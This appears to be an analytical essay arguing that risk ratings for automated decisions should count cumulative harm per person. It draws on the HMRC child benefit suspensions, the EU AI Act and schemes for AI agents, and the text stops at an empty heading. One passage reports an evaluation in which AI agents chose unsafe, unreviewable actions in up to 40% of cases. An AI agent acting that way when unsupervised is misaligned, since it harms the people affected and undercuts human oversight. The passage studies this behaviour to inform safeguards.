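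Often no single organisation has done much to the person. In Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers thought experiment, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly turns up the current on all of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, yet "none of the torturers makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse" (Parfit, quoted in the New Statesman). Parfit at first concluded that we must sometimes judge acts by what people together do. *What We Together Do*, a later draft (Parfit, 1988), withdraws that claim and defends judging each act by its own effects. Each torturer's act can still be wrong on this view, because each press adds on average a thousandth of the severe pain to each of a thousand people, which is as much pain in total as one victim suffers.

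On either view, rounding small harms down to zero before adding them is a mistake. Suppose twenty companies each ask the same man for an extra identity check every month, and each check takes 15 minutes. Every company can rate its own check as negligible, but he spends five hours a month on the twenty checks.

*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) discusses a variant in which one torturer gives an imperceptible shock to victims already in severe pain from natural causes. In the first printing of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit indicated that this torturer also acts wrongly. If he was right, a bank that delays a customer's wages should consider her existing arrears, even if illness caused them. Unlike the torturer, who knows about the victims' pain, the bank may not know about the arrears. The bank is more to blame if she told it about them and it still treated the delay as harmless.

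### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan reject the claim that shared algorithms exclude more people from work, because the number of jobs determines how many candidates are left without one, whatever software the firms use. A shared algorithm seems to exclude more people only if we assume that each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people would then pass at least one firm's threshold if the firms used different algorithms, but the firms would also have to create more jobs to hire them.

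A shared algorithm is not always more likely than separate ones to exclude a particular person or group. If it ranks three candidates at random for two jobs, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, the same as with two independent random rankings. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are to all be biased against it, but under separate algorithms a candidate can miss out without being ranked last by any of them. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite and hires only one person.

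One argument for separate algorithms is that they may give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness and that separate ones may have none. They also doubt that everyone deserves a similar chance. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, always hiring the first comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Creel counts candidates as having had a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan compare candidates without such a score to sports teams that miss the playoffs, which still had a chance when the season began.

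A shared algorithm may not leave the same people out every year, since a good one should respond to new qualifications and recent performance, which will change its ranking. Separate algorithms can reject the same person repeatedly even when their rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate. A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still has no job.

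These replies work well against the claim that a shared algorithm must increase unemployment. The argument about changing rankings is weaker for the hiring vendor described earlier, which reused one set of game results for almost eleven months. Hedden and Raghavan also accept a different objection, that a shared algorithm may keep passing over good options and never learn that it was wrong. In their simulations, separate algorithms were better than an ordinary shared one at identifying the best options. But a shared algorithm that pooled all their information was about as good at this as the separate ones, and it made better choices while learning. Account closures carry the same risk, because a bank that closes an honest customer's account never sees how that customer would have behaved.

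### Bans, closures and fraud checks

Banks do not have a fixed number of accounts to offer. Suppose 100,000 honest people each have accounts at the same five banks, and each bank wrongly closes 1% of those accounts.

| | Unrelated errors | The same errors at every bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closures | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People who lose at least one account | About 4,900 | 1,000 |
| People who lose all five | Almost certainly none | 1,000 |

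The argument about jobs does not apply here, because shared errors raise the number of people without any account from zero to 1,000. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it does not apply to film awards either, since every jury can honour the same actor. They expect competition to limit the problem. A bank could likewise profit from honest customers whom its rivals refuse, but it would first have to find out that they are honest, and a shared fraud marker suggests they are not.

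The table also shows an advantage of shared errors, which is that about 3,900 fewer people lose an account. Whether shared or unrelated errors are better depends on the harm function. If a customer can easily use one of the other four accounts, unrelated errors are much better. But if losing even one account is a disaster, as it may be for someone who loses decades of email, shared errors could be better because fewer people suffer that loss.

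Fraud investigations are more like jobs when staff can handle only a fixed number. If a team investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring people each month, correcting an honest person's score to take them off the list makes room for someone else, so the month's total stays the same. But a fixed monthly capacity doesn't limit how often the team investigates the same person. Over a year, the 12,000 investigations could fall on 12,000 people once each, or on the same 1,000 people every month.

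When software holds payments before anyone investigates, a limit on staff does not limit the number of people harmed, and each extra hold makes the others last longer. Suppose the software holds 1,200 payments a month and clerks can clear only 1,000. After six months, 1,200 people are waiting, and a new case has more than a month's work ahead of it.

### Adding up harm across people

*Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, begins with harm to one individual. A decision harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default, which is the level of well-being treated as standard for that situation. The harm is the shortfall from the default, or from what would otherwise have happened if that is also below the default. For a benefit claimant, the default might be full payment on the due date. If a power failure would have delayed the payment until Friday anyway, the harm from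 holding it until Monday is three days' delay.

One way to measure a policy's total harm is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the results for everyone. Beckers and colleagues object that this ignores who suffers. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random from 100,000 gets the same total as one that inflicts the same harm on 1,000 poor African Americans. Similarly, certain harm to one known person counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same harm to each of 1,000 people, although many people find singling out a victim more troubling.

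One alternative is to weight probabilities as people seem to weight them, which can make singling someone out look better or worse. If people treat a risk of 0.001 as though it were 0.003, spreading it over 1,000 people gives a total of 3, compared with 1 for certain harm to one person. If they treat it as zero, the total is 0. Beckers and colleagues reject a rule that always exaggerates small risks, because people sometimes exaggerate them and sometimes ignore them. Ignoring small risks would be a poor rule for an agency, because a risk of 0.001 to each of 100,000 claimants still means about 100 people harmed.

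Their proposal for fairness is more useful. The assessor lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The total is the sum of everyone's harm, plus a penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. The list can include every group of up to five people, and therefore every individual. In practice, the assessor can check only the person with the highest expected harm, because no group's average can exceed that person's harm.

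In the example of 12,000 false flags, the average is 0.12 per person. If everyone faces the same rate, nobody's expected number is above the average and no penalty applies. In the concentrated case, 2,000 people each expect 3.6 flags, which would trigger the penalty if the permitted gap above the average were 2. When everyone faces the same rate, 21 people still get three or more flags by bad luck, but they don't trigger the penalty because their risk was the same as everyone else's. They still need help, and a rising harm function would count the harm to them.

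The penalty's one serious weakness is that it is the same whether one person or 2,000 people are above the limit, so an agency that reduced the number from 2,000 to 20 would get no credit for fairness. Applying the penalty for each person above the limit would fix this, but somebody would still have to choose its size, and thus how much extra total harm to accept to protect one person. Many people would accept one £20 error to each of eleven people instead of ten to one person, but far fewer would accept one to each of a thousand people.

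### Randomising borderline decisions

A lottery can spread decisions across people when the evidence barely distinguishes between them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that people with weaker claims to a scarce good should still have some chance of getting it. Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair if the claims are far apart. A patient with a 1% chance of survival should not get a kidney ahead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore limit the lottery to cases near the cut-off.

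Suppose a programme has places for a quarter of its applicants. It gives half the places to the top eighth, then holds a lottery for the rest among the next quarter, with better odds for stronger claims. In one simulation of this method, the expected share of good choices fell by 2%, while systemic exclusion fell by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. The researchers also tested the method on Swiss data, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. Picking the highest predictions was right 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this rate by only 0.8%.

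The lottery can also depend on how much the models disagree. The researchers trained eleven models on different samples of the data. People selected by all eleven got places, and everyone else's chances depended on how many models selected them. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places with a loss of 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

Randomly choosing between models helps only if some of them judge the person correctly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the data. Under certain conditions, retraining on the same data with new random choices makes it much less likely that every model will fail the same person. But if the data contain nobody like that person, all the models can fail together. For example, if one person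 in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance to 0.7%. Similarly, if the training data label every late payroll entry as hidden income, ten models could all flag the woman with the housing benefit, and choosing one at random would make no difference.

The strongest objection to spreading errors is that an organisation would knowingly harm more people. In the example of 12,000 false flags, spreading the flags evenly instead of concentrating them raises the number of people flagged at least once from about 6,670 to 11,360. The additional 4,700 people could fairly ask why the agency deliberately shifted false flags from others onto them. A contractualist could answer that someone flagged once has a weaker complaint than someone flagged four times, but this answer becomes less convincing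 as the number of flags needed to catch the same fraud rises.

A lottery among cases near the cut-off can keep the number of additional honest people investigated low. Suppose an agency can carry out 200 more investigations and has 400 borderline cases. Fraud is present in 20% of the higher-scoring half and 18% of the lower-scoring half. Investigating the higher-scoring half would find 40 frauds. An equal lottery among all 400 would find 38 on average, so the agency would investigate two more honest people than if it followed the scores. If it drew the 200 from the whole population, where 1% commit fraud, it would find about two frauds and investigate about 38 more honest people than if it followed the scores.

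A lottery is acceptable for choosing whom to check, but not for deciding who is guilty. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because each defendant has a right to a judgment on the facts, regardless of how strong the case against anyone else is. The same reasoning applies to fraud markers and bans for misconduct. An agency can randomly select people for a check of its own records without accusing anyone, but it should not withhold their payments or record the selection as a sign of suspicion. If it knows why the software keeps wrongly flagging someone, it should fix the software instead of spreading the errors across more people.

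### Setting harm against the fraud prevented

Fraud checks can prevent real losses, and judging them only by their false flags would mean abolishing them. Suppose the software in the 100,000-person example also stops 2,000 fraudulent payments of £1,500 each a year, saving £3 million. If each of the 12,000 false flags does £100 of harm, the total harm is £1.2 million, and the checks seem worthwhile.

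With the rising function $h(n)=n^2$ and £100 per unit, the harm is about £1.3 million if the flags fall evenly and £3.6 million if they are concentrated. The net result is therefore a benefit of £1.7 million in the first case and a loss of £0.6 million in the second, even though the number of errors and the amount of fraud stopped are the same.

The agency can keep some checks and drop others. Suppose the payroll comparison that repeatedly flags the 2,000 people accounts for £1 million of the £3 million saved. If every flag does £100 of harm, the total for their 7,200 false flags is £720,000, so the comparison is worth keeping. Under the rising function, the total is about £3.1 million, so the agency should drop or replace the comparison. Replacing it would be better if fraudsters are likely to notice that a check is missing.

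Squaring may exaggerate the harm, so the agency should try other functions. With $h(n)=n^{1.5}$, which rises more slowly, the concentrated harm falls to about £2 million, and the checks as a whole are worthwhile again. But the false flags on the 2,000 people still cost nearly £1.5 million, more than the fraud that the payroll comparison prevents. The case for replacing that comparison therefore depends less on the choice of function than the case against the whole system does.

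It also matters who would bear the cost of the fraud. If 10 million taxpayers share a loss of £1 million, each loses 10p, which is a weak complaint beside someone's eviction. But bank fraud can take one pensioner's life savings, so holding a payment and releasing it may each severely harm someone. A bank that released every payment to avoid repeated delays would protect some customers but expose others to fraud. Banks should therefore count prevented losses by person too, and compare the customers they save from ruin with those their checks push into arrears.

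## What present risk tiers count

Most organisations rate the harm of an automated system once, before they start using it, and choose its safeguards based on that rating. Officials at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, rated the risk of error "remote" and the harm "minimal" before HMRC used travel records to look for people claiming child benefit from abroad. HMRC then stopped payments to more than 14,000 families who were entitled to them.

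### Child benefit and the travel records

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. Some families move abroad, lose their entitlement and keep receiving the money. To find these families, HMRC used passenger data that airlines send to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, describes a pilot that ran from March to December 2024.

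HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 606 of these before contacting anyone, 527 of them because payroll records suggested they still worked in the UK. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and estimated the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. The remaining 39%, or 1,411 families, were entitled to their payments but lost them for a time.

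HMRC changed the process before the first large rollout, in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end. It also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. The Home Office mistakenly searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, and it stopped the family's payments at the start of each one.

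Airlines send the passenger data before departure, so the data show who intended to fly. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes a woman who was in intensive care with sepsis, missed her flight and lost her payments as a result. HMRC used only flight data, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared never to have returned, as did people in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin and crossed the land border.

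The Detail's account draws on HMRC's data protection assessment, released under freedom of information law. Officials recognised that the travel data might wrongly suggest that a family had emigrated, but they rated this risk "remote" and "tolerable" and the severity of the harm "minimal". They expected appeals to correct errors. In a separate equality assessment, HMRC predicted that the checks would catch some eligible families, fewer than 1% of recipients, and that those families would face a small administrative burden.

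The 1% forecast was correct, since all 23,794 enquiries together involved about 0.3% of the families who receive child benefit. But about 60% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. HMRC already had this figure from its pilot, where it was 39%, and removing the payroll check was bound to raise it.

A rating of "minimal" makes sense only if the harm is the effort of answering a letter. At the 2026–27 rates, a suspension costs a family with two children about £45 a week until HMRC restores and backdates the payments. Parents also had to collect bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors, and some reported being told to repay earlier benefit. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one per enquiry. If the wrongly suspended families were of average size, they had about 24,000 children.

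All this harm came from a single flag per family. HMRC opened one enquiry per claimant, and there is no published evidence that anyone went through two. Families could still be flagged again, since a parent in Belfast who flies home through Dublin once will probably do so again. HMRC says it is planning steps to avoid investigating people again for the same risk.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had made no automated decisions, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. Under the definition used here, a decision is automated if nobody judges the case first. The initial checks that remained covered matters such as whether the claimant had died or was already under another enquiry, and HMRC stopped the money before asking the family anything. The travel match therefore seems to have effectively determined most of the suspensions, although people decided who finally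 lost the benefit.

The watchdog found that nobody at HMRC had overall responsibility for the project. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form without formally assessing the risks or consulting HMRC's own customer service specialists. HMRC measured ineligible claims and money saved, but could not say how long eligible families had waited for their payments. It pointed instead to low levels of complaints and compensation. By April 2026, compensation came to £3,200 for 51 people. These low levels are weak evidence of little harm, because a parent who has just got the money back may not have the energy to complain.

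The checks also found many people who should not have been paid. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, and the watchdog advised it to keep using such data, but more carefully. HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, again starting with the payroll check. It added ferry and rail data, excluded Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland, and ignored absences from before the child's birth. The first form now has 15 questions, and families get a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything.

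HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter (Marks, 2026). It had closed about 650 and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. The ineligible share will probably rise as more cases close, because eligible families tend to reply first. In the 2025 rollout, it was 8% of the cases closed by December and 39% of those closed by the following July.

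### How many families were wrongly suspended

Published counts range from "more than 3,600" to 17,048 because officials and journalists counted different things on different dates. Both figures come from *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026), which reports what Marks told the committee in November 2025 and January 2026. A National Audit Office press summary gives "over 8000".

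| Count | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3,600 | November 2025 | Payments restored so far | Dunton |
| Almost 15,000 | 30 November 2025 | Families described as legitimate claimants | The Detail |
| 12,800 | December 2025 | Families confirmed eligible, case closed | Marks |
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Payments resumed | Dunton |
| 8,829 | April 2026 | Families confirmed eligible by means other than the payroll check | National Audit Office |
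| 14,156 | April 2026 | Those 8,829 and another 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check | National Audit Office |
| About 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | All families confirmed eligible | Marks |

"Over 8000" evidently refers to the 8,829 families and leaves out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared when it brought back the payroll check. Those 5,327 belong in the count because they lost their payments too. Running the check first would have spared roughly 5,300 families, but roughly 8,800 other eligible families would still have had their payments stopped. Dropping the check was a serious mistake, though it accounts for well under half of the wrongful suspensions.

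The two December figures differ by about 4,200, apparently because HMRC had restarted payments to that many families before it finished their enquiries. The number of open cases fits this explanation, since Marks gave 5,600 in January but his later table shows 10,000 for the same month-end, a difference of 4,400. The Detail's count for November is also about 4,200 higher than the number in his table, so it probably includes resumed payments. A resumed payment doesn't prove that a family was wrongly flagged, because HMRC eventually confirmed only 14,400 families as eligible and so must have restarted payments to roughly 2,600 whom it later found ineligible or had still not decided on.

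The April figures for ineligible claims also differ, but by less. The watchdog counted 9,010 and Marks about 9,500, because the watchdog treated as undecided 507 cases that HMRC had reopened at the claimants' request.

The best current figure is about 14,400 families, or 61% of closed cases, but it could be too high or too low. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It may also have wrongly ruled some families ineligible. It closed about 8,600 of the ineligible cases in January and February, and Dunton reports that in the 5,600 cases open before then, people had not answered HMRC's letters and calls. HMRC took this to mean that they had emigrated, but some may have moved house. Claimants who asked HMRC to reconsider have already reduced the ineligible total from 9,600 to 9,300.

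The average also combines very different regional rates. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. An HMRC director told the committee that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is doubtful. If 90% of those 140 families had been eligible, HMRC would have found about 126, compared with the 55 or so predicted by the pilot's average rate, a difference that anyone sorting the results by region would have noticed.

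### The unit in the law

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The tier is the same whether a system's 12,000 errors affect 12,000 people once each or 4,000 people three times each.

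Some software that can do a lot of harm to one person is not on the list. The list includes credit scoring but explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's system for holding suspicious payments would usually not count as high-risk. The Act also applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. HMRC's search for absences of 12 weeks and Robodebt's averaging would probably both fall outside the Act, even in an EU country.

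Article 7(2) lists more factors that the European Commission must weigh when it considers adding a use to Annex III. They include how widely people use the system, how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group. The Commission must also consider how far people depend on the outcome and how easily someone can correct or reverse it. It may not treat outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This rule is stricter than the common assumption that a hold does no damage if a clerk lifts it within days.

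Several of these factors would have pointed to a higher rating for the child benefit checks, since families depend on the money and could not opt out. But the factor for scale is the number of people affected, and no factor covers how often the system harms the same person. An assessor could treat repeated harm as evidence of intensity, but would have to think of it unprompted.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state how long and how often they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, and what harm people in those categories may suffer. A benefit agency could truthfully answer "every month" and "all claimants". From those answers and an estimated error rate, it could estimate how many people it would wrongly flag three or more times in a year,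 but Article 27 does not require it to do so. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's ban on social scoring, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025 and does concern individuals over time. It prohibits evaluating or classifying people over a period by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment of either of two kinds. The first is treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, and the second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Under this test, information about a person's conduct accumulates, but the harm software does to them is considered only once the score leads to such treatment. The ban might still apply to an agency that let a series of old flags count heavily against a claimant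 in an unrelated service.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments. It applies to simple rule-based software as well as AI, so it would cover a Canadian version of the travel match. The department fills in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The levels describe a decision's likely effect on rights, health, economic interests and the environment. Level I effects are slight and usually "reversible and brief", while Level IV effects are very high and usually permanent. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

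A nine-day hold is almost a textbook example of a reversible and brief effect. A department that rated the housing-benefit software by one such hold could let it keep deciding alone, however many holds the same claimant received. A careful department could answer the assessment questions for a year of decisions instead of a single decision. It must also monitor outcomes on a schedule, and it could sort them by person. But neither the assessment nor the monitoring has to be done by person, and a lower level means less work for the department.

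The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for adverse effects and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal.

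The memorandum leaves open whether an agency should judge significance by one decision or by everything that happens to a person in a year. Four holds in a year may well be significant even if one is not. The phrase "principal basis" also lets an agency make HMRC's argument that a match only prompts an enquiry and that its staff make the decision.

### The unit in schemes for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as resolving a customer's complaint. Agents can act quickly and often, so the people who deploy them need rules for when an agent must stop and ask. Singapore's government launched guidance on this in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June (*Model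 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

IMDA advises organisations to assess each intended use of an agent by impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, what it can change, and whether someone can undo the change. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task, among other things. IMDA also warns that a mistake at one step can grow at later steps, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders the wrong amount of stock. This warning concerns errors that compound within one task, so it would not cover four unrelated mistakes about the same customer in four separate tasks.

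In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos sorted internal IT requests into tiers by scoring each type on how severe an error would be, how reversible it would be and whether a human could realistically review each step. The lowest tier, which includes password resets and access requests, accounts for 60% of tickets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. In the middle tier, engineers must approve the agent's proposals. The agent does not handle requests in the highest tier.

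The company's reasoning is that errors in the lowest tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is probably true of passwords. The same design would be riskier in a benefit office, because an audit of individual tickets rarely catches repetition. Suppose the reviewer checks a random 5% of tickets and the agent makes four mistakes about one person. The chance that at least two of the four are in the sample is

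$$1-0.95^4-4(0.05)(0.95)^3\approx 0.014$$

or about one in seventy. Even then, the reviewer would have to remember the name from one audit to the next.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) includes separate scores for accumulation. The assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious risk. One dimension, "temporal coupling", covers how risk compounds over time, on a scale from isolated actions to continuous feedback loops. Another, "aggregation risk", is described as "harm through accumulation".

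Aggregation risk seems to refer mainly to what an agent can infer by combining pieces of information, rather than to cumulative harm. Its top score is for "cross-session or inferential" aggregation, and it is listed between dimensions about data. Neither dimension specifies a number, such as how many errors about one person would earn a 3. The dimension for scale, "blast radius", gives harm to a single user the lowest score, which works against counting harm by person.

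An agent's risk tier can depend heavily on the assessor. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues place agents that handle payments, claims and approvals in the middle tier. They give these agents the lowest score for temporal coupling, aggregation risk, blast radius and reversibility. They also give the agents a 1 for "action authority", although their rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would have moved the agents to the highest tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and plan to refine the definitions.

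*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft about banks, and its first author is a former acting head of a US banking regulator. It proposes a standard document for each deployed agent, stating how autonomously the agent acts, where it acts, what kinds of action it takes and under what controls. The draft's five autonomy tiers run from software that only reads or suggests to software that acts without waiting for approval, such as a card-fraud system that declines payments within milliseconds.

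The document lists twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by reversibility. Placing a hold and blocking a card are "partially reversible" and rank below moving funds, which is irreversible. The document also records "population scope", the range of parties the agent affects. If the fraud system blocks the same traveller's card on ten trips, each block stays within its permitted class, and the population scope is still one person.

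Hsu and colleagues list the units that existing kinds of assurance examine: the model or product, the enterprise, the agent and its credentials, and the individual action. They add the deployment, and note that the EU's AI Act classifies use cases. The list does not include the affected person. They do make two useful proposals, that test reports should include recurring failures and that each agent must meet certain minimum conditions however well it performs on average. A bank could make one of those conditions a limit on false blocks per customer, but the draft does not include such a limit.

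*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an agent notices risk by itself. The researchers took 157 records of agents at work, cut each off just before a risky step and asked 20 models what they would do next. They varied six features: how harmful the action is, how many entities it touches, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on it, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether anyone can restore what it changes. A panel of three AI models judged the answers.

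The leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases where they could not safely do what the user had requested. Of 86 answers that were safe in the original situation, 45 became unsafe when nobody could review the action before it took effect. When the scale changed instead, 14 of 78 safe answers became unsafe. These results are a reason not to rely on an agent's own caution when it decides alone.

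They provide little evidence about repeated harm, because scale in this test means how many distinct entities one action affects. Holding one claimant's payment for the fourth time therefore counts as the same scale as holding it for the first. Shang and colleagues also note that they measure only the next decision, not how effects compound over a full run. Their method could be adapted quite easily by comparing an agent's answers when the record lists no earlier holds on a claimant and when it lists three.

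### Schemes that mention cumulative impact

A recital explaining the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems treats significant harm as including harms that accumulate over time. A company therefore could not defend such a system by showing that each nudge was trivial. The Act does not extend this idea to its factors for high-risk systems, and it provides no method for adding up the harms.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) would have assessors consider cumulative impacts more generally. It is a proposal for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. The project team begins with a preliminary risk analysis, then works out the possible harms in detail with people the system may affect. They agree on measures to reduce the harms and reassess them as circumstances change. Of the schemes described here,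 this one gives a claimant the best chance to explain that the fourth hold was much worse than the first.

The framework is less help with measurement. Its numerical risk index scores the number of rights-holders affected. A system that harms 4,000 people three times each would score no higher on this measure than one that harms 4,000 people once, and possibly lower than one that harms 12,000 people once. Assessors may note that harm accumulates, but the framework sets no period over which to count it and no threshold at which the rating must change.

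Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, examined American, European and Japanese rules and concluded that they miss some kinds of harm or ignore their cumulative effects. Her main concern is intrusions that people barely notice, such as repeated data collection, which may reveal far more about a person's life after a hundred small instances than after one. Her proposals include impact assessments that require developers to address compounded harms. She says such assessments often focus on groups and overlook differences between individuals, so she would combine them with individual rights and disclosure duties. Her criticism also applies to most of the recent schemes for AI agents, which appeared after she wrote.

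| Scheme | What it rates | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A use of AI | Intensity of the harm | Ease of correction | Number of people, or effect on one group | Not a factor |
| Canada's directive | A type of decision | Four levels of effect | From brief and reversible to permanent | Effects on individuals and communities | Duration only |
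| US memorandum | A use of AI | Legal, material, binding or significant effect | No separate factor | No separate factor | No count by person |
| IMDA | A use of an agent | Tolerance for error, access to sensitive data | Whether someone can undo the change | Number and importance of business processes | Errors that grow from step to step |
| Liu and colleagues | An agent | Spread over several dimensions | Score from 1 to 3 | "Blast radius", lowest for one user | Two dimensions, neither tied to a person |
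| Hsu and colleagues | A deployed agent | Effect on customers and markets | Twelve classes of action | Range of parties affected | Recurring failures in tests |
| Shang and colleagues | An agent's next action | Harmfulness, vulnerability of the target | Whether someone can restore what changed | Entities that one action touches | Not tested |
| Leslie and colleagues | An AI project | Gravity of the harm | Whether a remedy is possible | Number of rights-holders | Cumulative impact, without a threshold |

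Most of these schemes would give the fourth hold on the woman's housing benefit the same rating as the first. Schemes that count vulnerability would rate the fourth higher, because she had no savings left by October. But an assessor who rated the software before the agency switched it on could not have known she would run out of savings, and an agent deciding on the October payment would have that information only if someone had given it the record of the first three holds.

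## Setting a tier by cumulative harm

Most methods for setting a tier start from a single decision. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) estimates the expected loss per decision by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at the chosen level of automation, and the average severity of that harm. It then adds the costs of automation and human oversight to find the level of automation with the lowest total. An agency could use this to estimate the value of a clerk's review, which lowers the chance that a failure causes harm. But under this method, as under most existing schemes, the fourth hold on the woman's housing benefit gets no higher a rating than the first unless an assessor thinks to raise the severity.

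To count by person, the agency gives each kind of adverse decision a harm score $h$ and adds up the scores for each person $i$ over the past twelve months to get a total, $H_i$. The agency can turn these totals into a tier in at least three ways.

### Three rules

A volume rule raises the tier when the expected number of adverse decisions per person passes a threshold $k$. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that check $j$ goes against person $i$, and there are $N$ people, the rule is

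$$\text{raise the tier if}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_{ij}>k$$

The agency can apply this rule before it switches the software on, using the planned number of checks and the error rate from a pilot. But the rule doesn't account for whether errors are concentrated on the same people. In the example of 12,000 false flags among 100,000 people, the expected number is 0.12 per person whether or not they are. The rule works better if the agency can guess who is at risk and calculate the number for them separately. For the 2,000 people with a 30% monthly rate, the expected number is 3.6 false flags each.

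A worst-hit rule sets the tier by the average harm to a small share $q$ of people, those with the highest totals:

$$W_q=\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i=1}^{qN}H_{(i)}$$

Here $H_{(1)}$ is the highest total, $H_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. This rule does respond to concentration, but it needs a record that links decisions to people, so the agency can use it only after a pilot or some months of operation. The share also has to suit the size of the population. If a wrongful suspension of child benefit scores 5 points, the roughly 14,400 families whose benefit HMRC wrongly suspended have a combined total of 72,000 points. The benefit goes to 6.9 million families, so the worst-hit 1% would be 69,000 families. Most of them lost nothing, so the average would be about 1 point. With a share of 0.1%, the average would be 5.

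Finally, a cap limits the harm that software may do to any one person in the period, whatever the average. Before each adverse decision, the agency checks that

$$H_i+h\le C$$

If the new decision would take the person's total above $C$, the software may not make it alone. The cap raises the tier only for that person's case.

### Dose limits for radiation workers

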